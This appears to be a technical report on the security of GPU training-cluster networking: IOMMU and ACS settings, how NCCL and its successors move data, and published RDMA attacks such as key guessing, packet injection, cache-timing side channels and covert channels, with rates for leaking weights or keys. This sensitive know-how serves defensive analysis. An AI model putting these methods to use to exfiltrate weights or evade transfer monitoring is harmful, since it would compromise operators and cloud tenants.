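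The IOMMU checks only requests that arrive at the root complex, the part of the CPU where PCIe meets main memory. If two devices share a PCIe switch, the switch can pass a request directly from one to the other without the IOMMU checking it. Access Control Services (ACS) are settings in PCIe switches and ports that can send such requests up to the root complex instead, but doing so removes the direct path that makes GPUDirect RDMA fast.

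NVIDIA advises disabling ACS on PCIe switches in bare-metal machines, which run training without a virtual machine. It warns NCCL users that redirecting traffic to the root complex can cause a significant slowdown or even a hang. NVIDIA gave the same warning in its documentation for NCCL 2.9.6, and AMD too advises disabling ACS on bare metal.

The May 2026 edition of the GPUDirect RDMA manual also requires operators to disable the IOMMU or set it to pass-through, so that device addresses equal physical addresses. The setup in *Set Up GPUDirect RDMA*, a guide from the US physics laboratory SLAC, starts Linux with the IOMMU off. Under Linux, pass-through normally gives the device access to all of main memory, so it offers little protection against a malicious card.

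NVIDIA's sample script for disabling ACS clears the settings on every PCI device that has them. In NVIDIA's H200 server, some switches connect a solid-state drive as well as a GPU and a network card, so the script also opens a path from the drive to the GPU that the training traffic doesn't need.

### Why the detour slows or stops transfers

A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 63 GB/s in each direction. If a GPU and a 400-gigabit network card share a switch and exchange data at 50 GB/s each way, their own connections can carry the traffic on the direct path. If ACS sends all the traffic through the root complex, every byte goes up the connection between the switch and the CPU and back down, so that connection would need to carry 100 GB/s each way. Other devices on the switch may also need it.

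The root complex can also be a bottleneck. In the 2014 tests, GPU-to-GPU transfers ran at 3.7 GB/s through the CPU and about 7 GB/s through a switch. Those processors are old, and NVIDIA's current NCCL advice gives no figure for the slowdown, so it could be larger or smaller on a modern server.

The PCIe standard doesn't require a root complex to forward requests between devices on different ports. If the root complex doesn't forward them, the card can hang, waiting for data that never arrives. NVIDIA also blames bugs, mostly in chipsets, for direct transfers that perform badly or fail.

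### Keeping the direct path in virtual machines

Virtual machines need ACS. A cloud provider may assign a network card and a GPU to a customer's virtual machine, and the IOMMU must stop those devices from reaching other customers' memory. The customer's software also uses addresses that are valid only inside the virtual machine, which must be translated.

Address translation services (ATS) let the card obtain the translation in advance:

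1. The card sends the IOMMU an address from the virtual machine.
2. The IOMMU looks it up in the table for that virtual machine, and returns the physical address if the card may use it.
3. The card stores the answer and marks its later requests to that address as already translated.
4. The switch sends marked requests directly to the GPU. Unmarked requests still go to the root complex for checking.

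NVIDIA leaves ATS off by default on its network cards, so the operator has to enable it on each card and restart the host. The operator must also configure ACS as follows, and again after every restart.

| ACS setting | Effect when on | Bare metal, NCCL advice | Virtual machine with ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source Validation | Blocks requests that carry another device's identifier | Off | On |
| Translation Blocking | Blocks requests marked as translated | Off | Off |
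| Request Redirect | Sends requests between devices up to the root complex | Off | On |
| Completion Redirect | Sends the replies up as well | Off | On |
| Upstream Forwarding | Passes on traffic that a lower switch has sent up | Off | On |
| Egress Control | Blocks traffic between chosen ports | Off | Off |
| Direct Translated P2P | Lets marked requests take the direct path | Off | On |

This arrangement gives up less protection than disabling ACS, but it relies on the card to mark requests correctly, because the switch cannot check whether the IOMMU approved the address. Malicious firmware on the card could choose a physical address and mark it as translated. The IOMMU normally accepts such requests to main memory too, so the attack might reach the host and other virtual machines. For this reason, Linux does not enable ATS for devices it classes as untrusted, such as those on external ports.

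In the virtual machine arrangement, direct transfers work even though the IOMMU translates addresses. The two can therefore be used together in some cases, although the GPUDirect RDMA manual describes them as incompatible unless device and physical addresses are identical.

Recent bare-metal systems no longer need ACS to be fully off either. For its GB300 system with ConnectX-8 cards, NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* requires some ACS settings to be on, and tells operators to remove an older package that forces them all off. The card has a second PCIe connection, called Data Direct, on the same switch as the GPU. Request Redirect is off on the card's side and on at the GPU's side, while Completion Redirect is on at the card's side and off at the GPU's. The card's reads of GPU memory and the GPU's replies therefore travel directly between the two, while requests from the GPU to other devices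 go to the root complex. Source Validation also stops the card from using another device's identifier, but none of these settings protects the GPU from the card.

### What an attacker could reach

Controlling the card's firmware has different consequences from controlling its driver. On bare metal, the driver is part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls it can read main memory and change the IOMMU and ACS settings. In a virtual machine, the driver is part of the customer's system, and the IOMMU can confine it.

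| Configuration | Direct path at full speed? | With control of the card's firmware | With control of the card's driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal, IOMMU off or in pass-through, ACS off | Yes | All main memory, GPU memory visible on PCIe, and other devices | Everything the kernel can reach |
| Bare metal, IOMMU translating, ACS fully on | No: slow, or may hang | Only the memory opened to the card | Everything the kernel can reach |
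| Bare metal GB300 with NVIDIA's ACS settings | Yes | Visible memory of the neighbouring GPU, and main memory if the IOMMU is off or in pass-through | Everything the kernel can reach |
| Virtual machine, ACS on, ATS off | No | Only memory and devices of that virtual machine | Only memory and devices of that virtual machine |
| Virtual machine, ACS on with the direct exception, ATS on | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Potentially the host and other virtual machines | Only that virtual machine, if the card's firmware is honest |

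"Visible" GPU memory means at least the buffers that a program has pinned for transfers. An attacker might also reach the rest of the GPU's memory through the control registers that GPUs expose on PCIe. Access to main memory is at least as serious, because a network card that can overwrite the kernel can take over the machine, including the training process and the weights. GPU TEEs, which a later section covers, are designed to protect GPU memory even if the machine has been taken over.

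An operator can have both a translating IOMMU and full speed by running the whole training job inside one large virtual machine. NVIDIA's example for the H200 server gives a single virtual machine 88 of the 96 processor cores. Unlike the usual bare-metal set-up, the virtual machine confines a compromised driver, but the card's firmware remains in the trusted computing base.

To block the network card's firmware from GPU memory, an operator must use a translating IOMMU, enable ACS fully, and stage transfers through main memory. The card could then reach only the staging buffers, though it would still handle any unencrypted weights that pass through them. Staging may be acceptable on slower links, or for jobs that communicate little, because it generates 1,600 GB/s of memory traffic only when all eight links run at full speed in both directions.

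## How NCCL and RCCL carry out a collective operation, 2015 to 2026

In most training clusters, NCCL or RCCL registers GPU memory with the network card and determines what data the card sends. The library's design therefore affects how much memory other machines can access and whether any software on the CPU can observe a transfer.

### From one machine to many

NVIDIA released NCCL at the end of 2015 as an open-source library for communication between GPUs in a single machine. Programs that ran on several machines needed another library for the network, usually an implementation of MPI, the message-passing standard in scientific computing. NCCL 2 added transfers between machines in 2017, but NVIDIA distributed it only in compiled form. Outsiders could not read the code that sent their gradients over the network for about a year, until NVIDIA reopened the source with version 2.3 in 2018.

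AMD builds RCCL from NCCL's public code, which it converts to HIP, its GPU programming interface. RCCL keeps NCCL's function names and many of its settings, so PyTorch can use either library with few changes. RCCL can also inherit NCCL's flaws, and a fix in NCCL reaches AMD's users only after AMD adopts it.

### Setting up the group

Suppose 16 GPUs in two machines must sum their gradients, with one process for each GPU. One process creates a unique identifier, which contains a random number and the network address where that process listens. PyTorch gives this identifier to the other 15 processes, and each of them passes it to NCCL. In the bootstrap stage, the processes find each other over ordinary TCP connections and exchange details of their GPUs and network cards. This creates a communicator, an object that represents the group in all later operations.

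A process that has the identifier and can reach the listening address can try to join the group, so the identifier works somewhat like a shared password.

Each process also detects how the GPUs and network cards in its machine are connected. To move data between GPUs in one machine, NCCL uses NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU link, when it is available. Otherwise, it can use PCIe or pass the data through main memory. Hu and colleagues describe how, in some machines with two CPUs, NCCL instead sends the data out through one network card and back in through another because the connection between the CPUs is a bottleneck. Data moving between two GPUs in the same machine can therefore still travel over the network.

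NCCL then arranges the GPUs in rings and trees. A ring all-reduce on 1,024 GPUs takes 2,046 rounds. In the tree version, the GPUs in each machine form a chain, and the machines form a binary tree. If the 1,024 GPUs are in 128 machines of eight, a sum takes about 14 steps to reach the top of the tree, and the result takes about 14 more to come back down. Roughly half the machines in a binary tree have no others below them, so they do less work. NCCL therefore uses two trees, arranged so that no machine has others below it in both. When Hu and colleagues tested up to 16 machines of the Swiss supercomputer Alps, the ring was faster for large messages and the tree for small ones.

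NCCL can also have suitable network switches sum the gradients, which reduces the data that has to travel. The switches must then be able to read the gradients, so they become part of the trusted computing base.

### Settings and plugins from outside the library

Environment variables, which a program receives when it starts, can override many of these choices. For example, NCCL_PROTO selects the protocol, NCCL_IB_QPS_PER_CONNECTION sets the number of queue pairs, and NCCL_TOPO_FILE names a file that describes the hardware layout. NCCL also reads settings from a system-wide configuration file and one in the user's home directory.

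A cloud provider or network card maker can support its own network without changing NCCL by supplying a plugin that replaces NCCL's networking code. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the plugin can be a shared library, a file of compiled code that a running program loads. The file is normally called libnccl-net.so, and the environment variable NCCL_NET_PLUGIN can select a different one. NCCL also accepts plugins for tuning and for measuring performance.

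A plugin runs inside the training process with the same rights as NCCL. NCCL checks which version of the interface the plugin supports, but not who wrote it. An attacker who can replace the plugin file or set the environment variable that selects it can run code with access to the weights. Anyone who controls the environment of an ordinary Linux program can usually do the same kind of thing with the LD_PRELOAD variable, so this risk is not specific to NCCL. The more important effect of the plugin mechanism is that it adds another supplier's code to the trusted computing base, and NCCL's public source doesn't show what that code does.

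### Channels and protocols

For each operation, NCCL divides the data among several channels. Each channel is handled by one group of GPU threads running on one streaming multiprocessor (SM), the GPU's general-purpose computing unit. A single SM cannot keep a fast link busy, and separate channels can use separate network cards. Each channel has a fixed buffer, typically divided into eight slots, so the GPU can fill one slot while the card sends another. With too many channels, the pieces become too small to fill the slots, which wastes network capacity, so NCCL uses fewer channels for small messages.

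NCCL also chooses one of three protocols, which differ in how the receiver knows that data is complete. Hu and colleagues give these figures for version 2.19.1:

| Protocol | How the receiver knows the data is complete | Size of a slot | Share of peak bandwidth | Delay per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | It waits for the whole chunk | 512 KiB | Nearly all | About 6 µs |
| LL (low latency) | A 4-byte flag accompanies every 4 bytes of data | 32 KiB, half of it data | 25 to 50% | About 1 µs |
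| LL128 | An 8-byte flag accompanies every 120 bytes of data | 600 KiB, of which 562.5 KiB is data | About 95% | About 2 µs |

Simple uses memory fences, instructions that make sure all the data is in place before the receiver reads it. A fence takes time, but one is enough for a large chunk. LL avoids fences because each flag arrives together with its data, but half of what it sends is flags. LL128 sends far fewer flags, but it needs hardware that always writes 128 bytes as a unit. NCCL disables it on other hardware, where it could corrupt data.

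In the tests on Alps, LL and LL128 were fastest between machines for messages under 64 KiB. For messages of about a gigabyte, both were much slower than Simple because they had to process millions of flags. Within a machine, LL128 was only 5% slower than Simple on large messages. NCCL normally chooses the protocol using a model of the hardware and the message size, and Hu and colleagues recommend letting it do so in most cases.

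NCCL's LL protocol has to keep its buffers in main memory, where the CPU can check the flags quickly, so it cannot use GPUDirect RDMA. Many of NCCL's smallest messages therefore already pass through main memory, as they would have to if an operator kept the network card out of GPU memory.

### From the GPU to the network card

NCCL sends large messages between machines using the Simple protocol. It also uses GPUDirect RDMA if the GPU and the network card share a PCIe switch. Each chunk then travels as follows.

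1. The CPU starts NCCL's code on the GPU. The threads of each channel copy a chunk of the gradient from PyTorch's memory into a free slot.
2. On the receiving machine, NCCL's proxy thread announces that it also has a free slot. It writes a short "clear to send" message into the sender's memory by RDMA, with the address and remote key of the receiving buffer.
3. The sending GPU tells its own proxy thread that the chunk is ready.
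4. The proxy thread posts an RDMA write that sends the chunk to the address it has received. It follows this with a write that carries a short notice, which appears on the receiver's completion queue.
5. The sending card reads the slot from GPU memory, and the receiving card writes the chunk into the other GPU's memory.
6. The receiving proxy thread finds the notice. It then asks its own card for a dummy RDMA read that never leaves the machine. When this read finishes, all earlier writes have reached the GPU's memory.
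7. The receiving GPU adds the chunk to its own numbers and places the sum in a slot for the next GPU in the ring.

The "clear to send" message has its own queue pair, so it does not wait behind bulk data. For small messages, NCCL combines the data and the notice in a single request.

The slot size helps estimate how long a kernel check of every work request would take relative to the transfer itself. If each full Simple slot leaves as one request, it occupies a 400-gigabit link for about 10.5 µs. The estimated 168 ns of kernel time is 1.6% of that, or 8% if the kernel takes five times as long. A full LL slot occupies the link for only 0.66 µs, so the check would take 26% as long as the transfer, or 128% with the slower kernel. The way NCCL divides data therefore leaves time for a check on most of the gradient traffic.

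The proxy thread handles each of these requests on the CPU and has the address, size and destination of each, so an operator could record or check them there without an extra call to the kernel. This would help find faults or reconstruct what a job had sent. It would not stop an attacker who controls the training process, because the proxy thread is part of that process.

The fixed buffers also limit what other machines can reach. The remote key in step 2 gives access to a transfer buffer, not to the memory where PyTorch keeps the parameters. Someone who learns the key might alter the data in transit but cannot use it to write to the rest of the GPU's memory, as long as the network card checks keys correctly. The designers introduced the copy into a buffer for other reasons, and several newer designs remove it.

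### What Meta changed for more than 100,000 GPUs

Meta built the NCCLX library for Llama 4 to address two limitations that Si and colleagues identify in NCCL. NCCL copies data in and out of its buffers, and it runs most of each collective algorithm on the GPU.

The copying was a particular problem over long distances. Meta's cluster covers several buildings, and the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. NCCL sent chunks of 128 to 512 KB, too small to use the full bandwidth of such a long connection. Larger chunks would have needed larger buffers, and NCCL was already using about 10 GB of each GPU's 80 GB of memory in early Llama 4 experiments. A run had more than ten groups of GPUs, each with its own communicator and buffers.

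NCCLX's own transport, CTran, sends data directly from the sender's PyTorch memory to the receiver's. For messages of 1 to 128 MB between two GPUs, CTran was 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast as NCCL with copying. It also freed the SMs that had done the copying. NCCL's own zero-copy mode was similarly fast, but Meta could not use it in production because it worked poorly with PyTorch's memory management, so the advantage over NCCL came partly from better integration with PyTorch.

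Removing the copies caused senders to overload the network, because NCCL's small buffers had limited how much data could be in transit at once. CTran therefore splits messages into segments again and limits how many can be in transit, with higher limits for distant GPUs. Together with changes to load balancing and switch settings, this reduced the queues in Meta's switches by a factor of about ten compared with Llama 3 training.

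Slow start-up was another obstacle, because hardware faults often interrupt a job of this size. NCCL took more than four minutes to initialise with 96,000 GPUs. Beyond 64,000 processes, the queues for new TCP connections overflowed and machines dropped connections without an error message. Meta replaced NCCL's central bootstrap server with PyTorch's own service for finding other processes, which cut the time to form the first ring with 16,000 GPUs from 18.45 to 4.1 seconds. This change, faster algorithms and fewer exchanges together made initialisation up to 11 times as fast.

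Meta also wrote a fault-tolerant all-reduce. When a machine fails, a coordinator removes its group of GPUs, and the other groups continue training until a replacement is ready. With the same share of the GPU's computing units, this all-reduce took 9 to 18% less time than NCCL's.

At this scale, Meta therefore needed quick start-up, fault tolerance, lower memory use and less interference with computation, as well as bandwidth. None of this required taking the CPU out of network transfers. In CTran, a CPU thread runs the collective algorithm and posts each RDMA operation, while the GPU does any adding. Si and colleagues measured less than a microsecond for each synchronisation between the two. Meta gained speed even though CTran gives the CPU more control over communication than NCCL does.

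Sending without copying weakened one boundary, because CTran must register PyTorch's own memory with the network card. Registration is slow, with peaks of 100 milliseconds at Meta, so Meta's software keeps registrations for reuse or registers a large pool of memory in advance. A remote key can therefore give access to memory that holds parameters or gradients, and can stay valid for much of the job. An attacker on another machine who obtained the key might be able to change that data in place.

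### Letting the GPU post its own transfers

In ordinary NCCL, the CPU has to start every collective operation. This works well for an all-reduce of known size, but in a mixture-of-experts model, the GPU computes where to send each token. If the CPU needs that result before it can start the transfer, the CPU and GPU lose time waiting for each other.

NCCL 2.28 introduced functions that GPU code can call itself. Version 2.28.7 added those that send data to other machines, called GPU-Initiated Networking (GIN), according to NVIDIA's *Device-Initiated Communication*. GIN can reach the network in two ways.

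On the proxy path, the GPU writes a 64-byte description of the transfer into a queue in main memory. A CPU thread reads the description, posts the transfer through the network plugin, and then reports completion to the GPU. This path works with any network card that supports GPUDirect RDMA.

On the direct path, no CPU thread takes part. The GPU builds the work request in its own memory and rings the network card's doorbell. The card fetches the request from GPU memory and later records there that the transfer has finished. Hamidouche and colleagues required at least a ConnectX-6 Dx card for this, but NVIDIA now lists ConnectX-4 and newer.

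Hamidouche and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, measured both paths by sending messages of 4 to 128 bytes back and forth between two H100 GPUs. They also tested NVSHMEM, an older NVIDIA library that also lets GPU code start transfers.

| Library and path | What posts the transfer | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| NVSHMEM, through the CPU | CPU thread | 16.0 µs |
| GIN, direct | GPU | 16.7 µs |
| GIN, proxy | CPU thread | 18.0 µs |
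| NVSHMEM, direct | GPU | 24.3 µs |

Removing the CPU from GIN saved 1.3 µs on a round trip, or about 7%. The fastest of the four implementations used a CPU thread and the slowest did not, so the quality of the implementation mattered at least as much as whether a CPU was involved. The differences disappeared for larger messages.

This test has only one message under way at a time, however. In an all-to-all, a CPU thread has to prepare a message for each of the other participants in turn, whereas many GPU threads can work in parallel. Si and colleagues approximate the time as

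T = t × (N − 1) + S/B,

where t is the preparation time per message, N the number of participants, S the message size and B the bandwidth. When messages are small, the first term dominates. In Meta's measurements on 32 machines, exchanging control messages took half the total time and issuing the writes another 20%. A kernel check of 168 ns per message would add about 43 µs with 256 participants. The speed argument is therefore stronger here than for gradients, though Si and colleagues maintain that well-optimised CPU code can be about as fast as transfers started by the GPU.

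Hamidouche and colleagues also tested GIN with DeepEP, a library for mixture-of-experts models. Bandwidth and latency were mostly within 1 to 2% of the NVSHMEM version on up to 64 GPUs. These results show that GIN can replace NVSHMEM. They do not show how much a real mixture-of-experts model gains from bypassing the CPU, because the researchers did not test the direct path against the proxy path.

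On the direct path, the operator can no longer observe transfers through the proxy thread. After kernel bypass, that thread was the last CPU software that handled each transfer. Hamidouche and colleagues list host-side inspection and tracing as an advantage of the proxy path, and list only GPU-side tools for the direct path. Once set-up is complete, no CPU software receives the destination, address or size of a transfer, so an operator who wants these records must collect them on the GPU, in the network card or in the network.

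An intruder in the training process could tamper with the proxy thread's records, so losing them matters less for security than it may seem. NCCL uses the direct path when the hardware supports it, but an operator can avoid the loss by selecting the proxy path, which adds little time to individual messages, judging by the published figures.

GIN also makes updates harder. NVIDIA states that GPU code using it must be recompiled whenever NCCL is upgraded. An operator installing a security fix for NCCL may therefore have to rebuild part of the training software.

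### Moving data without the GPU's computing units

NVIDIA has meanwhile developed a design in which the CPU still controls the network. An SM cannot run the model's calculations while it is moving data, and *Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen et al., 2026) reports that the number of SMs NCCL needs to saturate NVLink has grown from 8 on Pascal GPUs to 32 on Blackwell GPUs. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, has 148 SMs.

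Zero-SM NCCL uses no SMs for communication. The GPU's copy engines, which are separate hardware units for moving memory, transfer data between GPUs joined by NVLink. For transfers to other machines, the GPU's command hardware sets a flag when the data is ready and waits for a second flag, which it can do without running a program on an SM. A CPU thread detects the first flag, posts the RDMA write, and sets the second flag when the transfer has finished.

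To measure the effect on computation, He and colleagues replayed 100 matrix multiplications, the main calculations in a language model, from a training run of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used one machine with eight B200 GPUs, each of which took part in a 144 MiB all-gather during the multiplications. The comparison includes NCCL's symmetric kernel, a newer method that normally occupies only a few SMs.

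| All-gather method | Thread blocks used | Median slowdown of the multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL's older ring | 32 | 32.9% |
| Symmetric kernel, forced to use more blocks | 32 | 24.0% |
| Symmetric kernel, default | 4 | 6.2% |
| Zero-SM NCCL | 0 | 3.9% |

The fall from 33% to 4% is thus relative to NCCL's older method, and the symmetric kernel had already achieved most of it. The remaining 3.9% came from competition for memory. In a similar test with Llama 3 8B and a smaller all-gather, Zero-SM NCCL slowed no multiplication by more than 0.2%, while the older ring slowed them by a median of 9.9%.

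The gains in complete training steps were smaller, because these multiplications are only part of a step. He and colleagues tested 19 training configurations on 32 or 64 GPUs, using the B200 machines and a GB200 NVL72 system, which joins 72 GPUs by NVLink. In sharded data parallelism, Zero-SM NCCL shortened steps by up to 3.5% compared with the older ring, but its results against the symmetric kernel were mixed.

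Pipeline parallelism gained up to 14.9%, mostly for a different reason. With NCCL's ordinary send and receive, a fast stage of the pipeline has to wait for a slower neighbour. With the new one-sided writes, it can leave its data in the neighbour's memory and continue. The benefit depends on how long GPUs would otherwise be idle. He and colleagues estimate that idle share as

b = (P − 1) / (M × V + P − 1),

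where P is the number of pipeline stages, M the number of small batches per step and V the number of separate pieces of the model on each GPU. With P = 8, M = 8 and V = 2, b is 7/23, or 30%. This was the configuration of the model that gained 14.9%. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, for which b was only about 2%, gained nothing.

Zero-SM NCCL was also slower in several cases:

- Small messages took longer. An all-gather of 1 KiB on one machine took 25 to 29 µs, compared with 12 to 18 µs for the methods that use SMs. Zero-SM NCCL overtook the symmetric kernel in bandwidth only at 128 to 512 MiB.
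- Training slowed down when the GPU was already waiting for the CPU. On the B200 machines, the CPU needed 77 to 86 µs to issue one all-gather, compared with 5 to 7 µs for the symmetric kernel.
- Short pipelines had too little waiting time to remove. A two-stage pipeline for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became 3.9% slower on the B200 machines.

The delay for small messages within a machine did not occur over the network. Sending 8 bytes to another machine took 15.9 µs with a one-sided write posted by the CPU and 31.4 µs with NCCL's ordinary send and receive. Large transfers used the link's full 50 GB/s with either method. Together with Meta's experience, this is good evidence that a network can reach high speed while each transfer remains visible to the CPU.

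Zero-SM NCCL copies data directly between the training program's own buffers, so the program must register them, and every GPU in the group receives their addresses. GIN needs similar registration, and each member receives the remote keys of all the others. As in Meta's library, the network card and the other machines can access the program's working memory, whereas NCCL's older design exposed transfer buffers instead.

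Zero-SM NCCL does not yet support all-reduce or reduce-scatter, because copy engines and network cards can move numbers but not add them. He et al. suggest that NVLink switches could do the adding. A job that uses sharded data parallelism can gather its parameters without SMs, but it still needs NCCL's GPU code to sum its gradients.

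## Attacks on the RDMA protocol, 2019 to 2025

With any collective communication library, the receiving network card accepts or rejects each transfer by comparing a few numbers in the packet with its own tables. These checks are good at catching mistakes, and in 2019 researchers began publishing tests of how well they work against an attacker who chooses the numbers deliberately.

### Why the research came late

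RDMA networks such as InfiniBand first became popular in supercomputing, where one organisation usually owned the whole network and knew who could log in. Keys there only had to be hard to match by accident. Microsoft Azure and Alibaba later used RoCE to deploy RDMA in large shared data centres, where the same checks had to separate customers who had no reason to trust each other.

Researchers rebuilt databases, key-value stores and graph-processing systems around RDMA. Tsai, Payer and Zhang write in *Pythia* (2019) that this work dealt with performance, usability and network protocols, and largely overlooked security. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* makes the same criticism of storage research, and lists the inability to audit accesses as one of the problems.

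In 2005 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, wrote that RDMA over internet protocols must allow integration with IPsec and TLS, the usual methods of encrypting and authenticating traffic. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020), which proposed encryption on the network card, quoted this requirement and noted that IPsec still did not support RDMA.

### Guessing a remote key

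Tsai and Zhang considered an attacker who is an ordinary customer of a service that keeps data in memory and lets customers read it by RDMA. The attacker wants to reach memory that belongs to someone else. Tsai and Zhang recorded the keys of the first 5,000 memory regions registered on a machine, using three generations of Mellanox cards (ConnectX-3, ConnectX-4 and ConnectX-5). All three produced keys in an obvious pattern, and the first 500 keys increased in sequence. Each region's local and remote keys were identical. They did not use the keys in an attack.

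Knowing the pattern greatly reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. If n keys are equally likely and the attacker never repeats a guess, finding one particular key takes (n + 1)/2 guesses on average. A random 32-bit key has 4,294,967,296 possible values, so finding it takes about 2.15 billion guesses. If the attacker knows that the key is one of 500 in a sequence, it takes about 250.

A wrong guess also ends a reliable connection, so the attacker must set up a new one before trying again. The table is based on the assumptions that this setup takes one millisecond and that the attacker already knows a valid address.

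| How the card chooses keys | Average number of guesses | Time with one connection |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with one valid key | 2.15 billion | 25 days |
| At random, with 500 valid keys, any of which will do | 8.6 million | 2.4 hours |
| In a known sequence of 500 | 250 | 0.25 seconds |

An attacker with 1,000 connections could divide these times by 1,000, reducing 25 days to 36 minutes. Even a random 32-bit key is therefore short by modern standards. However, the attacker would break about two billion connections in the process. The server's software can detect these failures and refuse further connections from the same client.

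The attacker must also supply an address inside the region. A Linux program can normally use 128 terabytes of addresses. If a 1-gigabyte region could be anywhere in that space, the attacker would have 131,072 places to try for each key. Guessing both a random key and a random address would take about 9,000 years with one connection, or about nine hours if the key were predictable. Linux actually places memory in a narrower range, which shortens the search.

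Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, examined these protections more systematically and carried out attacks on them. Taranov (2021) counts ten weaknesses, six attacks that the team implemented, and four kinds of attacker. The list that Taranov and Rothenberger published with their code includes several that make guessing easier:

- The key generator starts from a fixed state.
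- All users share one generator, so someone who registers a region of their own can infer which keys came shortly before.
- Programs often receive neighbouring addresses for successive regions, which helps an attacker guess the address as well.
- Servers put all their clients' queue pairs in a single protection domain. The card then accepts a correct key from any client, even if the server gave it to another.

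The list also includes implicit on-demand paging, which can give the card access to a program's entire address space under one key. This makes the address much easier to guess.

Better keys would fix only some of this, because anyone who can read the unencrypted traffic can copy a key, however random it is.

### Inserting packets into someone else's connection

Rothenberger and colleagues showed that an attacker who has no connection to the target can inject forged packets into an existing RoCE connection, because RoCE does not authenticate the sender of a packet. The attacker needed administrator rights on a machine in the network to forge the sender's address.

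*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement for an attacker on the same machine as the victim. The attacker has an ordinary account and shares a network card with the victim. The intended target was network storage, but the method works on any reliable RDMA connection, including those the kernel has opened.

The attack works because RDMA packets contain the receiver's queue pair number but not the sender's, and because network cards let a user create a queue pair aimed at a remote queue pair that already has a partner. The receiving card therefore can't tell the attacker's packets from the victim's. With TCP, the kernel prevents this by keeping users' connections separate and allowing only administrators to forge packets.

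The attacker still has to know the receiver's queue pair number and the current packet sequence number, each 24 bits long. Taranov and colleagues tested 31 cards of five models, three from Mellanox and two from Broadcom. Every card assigned queue pair numbers in sequence, starting from a low fixed value after a reboot, so the attacker had few candidates to try. Sequence numbers start at a random value when programs use the standard RDMA connection manager, but the receiving card ignores a packet with a wrong sequence number and leaves the connection intact, so the attacker can try them all. Trying all of the roughly 16.8 million values took 1.6 seconds on a ConnectX-6 Dx card, eight times as fast as with the ReDMArk tool.

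Guessing the wrong sequence number has no effect, but a wrong remote key in a packet that the card otherwise accepts ends the victim's connection. An attacker who can forge packets but doesn't know the key therefore gets one guess before the victim has to reconnect. Taranov and Rothenberger list deliberately disconnecting a victim this way as an attack in itself.

Taranov and colleagues also tested other ways to interfere with RDMA connections.

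| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result | Does IPsec stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject packets from the victim's machine | An ordinary account and the same card | It worked on both RoCE and InfiniBand | No |
| Inject packets from another machine | Administrator rights on that machine | It worked on both, once the machine had taken over the victim's network address | Yes |
| Forge congestion notices | Administrator rights on a machine in the network | A connection slowed from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s | Yes |
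| Forge disconnect requests | An ordinary account | Applications closed working connections | No |
| Use up the machine's RDMA connections | An ordinary account on that machine | Neither users nor the kernel could open new ones | No |

By then, some cards supported IPsec for RoCE. It did not stop an attacker on the victim's machine from injecting packets, because it applies one set of encryption keys to all RDMA traffic between two network addresses. When the attacker and victim shared a card, the card encrypted both users' packets with the same keys, and the receiver decrypted both.

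The congestion attack exploits a mechanism that RoCE networks use to avoid dropping packets. When a switch is busy, the receiver sends a notice telling the sender to slow down, and the sender's card slows down without checking where the notice came from. The attackers forged ten million of these notices over 20 seconds. When they aimed the notices at a different connection on the same card, the victim's speed did not change, which rules out packet volume as the cause of the slowdown.

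The connection manager does use secret numbers for disconnect requests, but it derives them all from one random value and a counter, so numbers issued close together are very similar. Within an hour, Taranov and colleagues found the secrets of connections on a machine they could log into. A forged request only notifies the application, but the applications they examined treated the request as genuine and closed the connection.

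### Timing leaks from the card's cache

A network card has room for only part of its tables of connections, memory regions and addresses. It caches recently used entries and fetches the rest from main memory over PCIe as needed. Tsai and Zhang found that a request takes measurably longer when the card must fetch an entry. All users of the card share this cache, so one user's requests can affect how long another's take.

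Tsai and colleagues turned this into a working attack in *Pythia*. The attacker is an ordinary client, on its own machine, of a server whose data several clients read by RDMA. It tries to learn whether another client has read a particular 4 KB page of the server's memory. The attacker reads other pages until the server's network card has discarded its entry for that page, waits, then reads the page and times the reply. A fast reply means that another client has read the page in the meantime.

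The main tests used three machines with 100-gigabit ConnectX-4 cards. From the delays, Tsai and colleagues inferred that the card's cache probably has 1,024 groups of 128 entries, with each address entry belonging to one of two groups. They could then clear the right entry with only 256 small reads. One attempt took 57 microseconds and correctly showed whether the victim had read the page 97% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, since the victim read the page in half of the trials.

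Tsai and colleagues inferred a layout with 131,072 entries, enough to cover 512 MB of memory at 4 KB per page. A GPU server registers far more memory than that, although it can use larger pages. ConnectX-5 cards leaked about as much as ConnectX-4, while the older ConnectX-3 showed a smaller timing difference. The researchers expected the difference to grow because cards were speeding up faster than PCIe and main memory.

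The attack also worked on CloudLab, a public research cloud, while other people were using 129 of the cluster's 199 machines, though its accuracy varied more there. Against Crail, a real key-value store, the version that needed only an ordinary client was right 79% of the time and took 0.3 milliseconds. Another version was right 96% of the time, but it took 19 milliseconds and required the attacker to run a program on the server.

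In every version, the attacker learns only that someone has used a page. The attack doesn't reveal the data or identify the client, and it cannot distinguish two accesses to the same page.

Two cooperating programs could use the same effect to pass data secretly, with one accessing a page to signal a 1 and leaving it alone to signal a 0. Tsai and colleagues sent about 20 kilobits per second this way, which is too slow to steal a large model directly. The weights of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, at 2 bytes per parameter, would take about ten years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only 13 milliseconds.

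### Starving other users of the same card

In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested a more recent card, NVIDIA's BlueField-3. Their attacker rents containers in a cloud where several customers share a machine. One container runs on the same machine as the victims and exchanges RDMA traffic with another on a different machine. The attacker follows the protocol throughout, and every container has its own virtual network device, the usual way to divide an RDMA card among containers.

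| Measurement of the victim | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, while the attacker created many queue pairs | 26.61 Gb/s | 1.64 Gb/s |
| Delay, while the attacker read ever-changing addresses | 1.56 µs | 1,746 µs |

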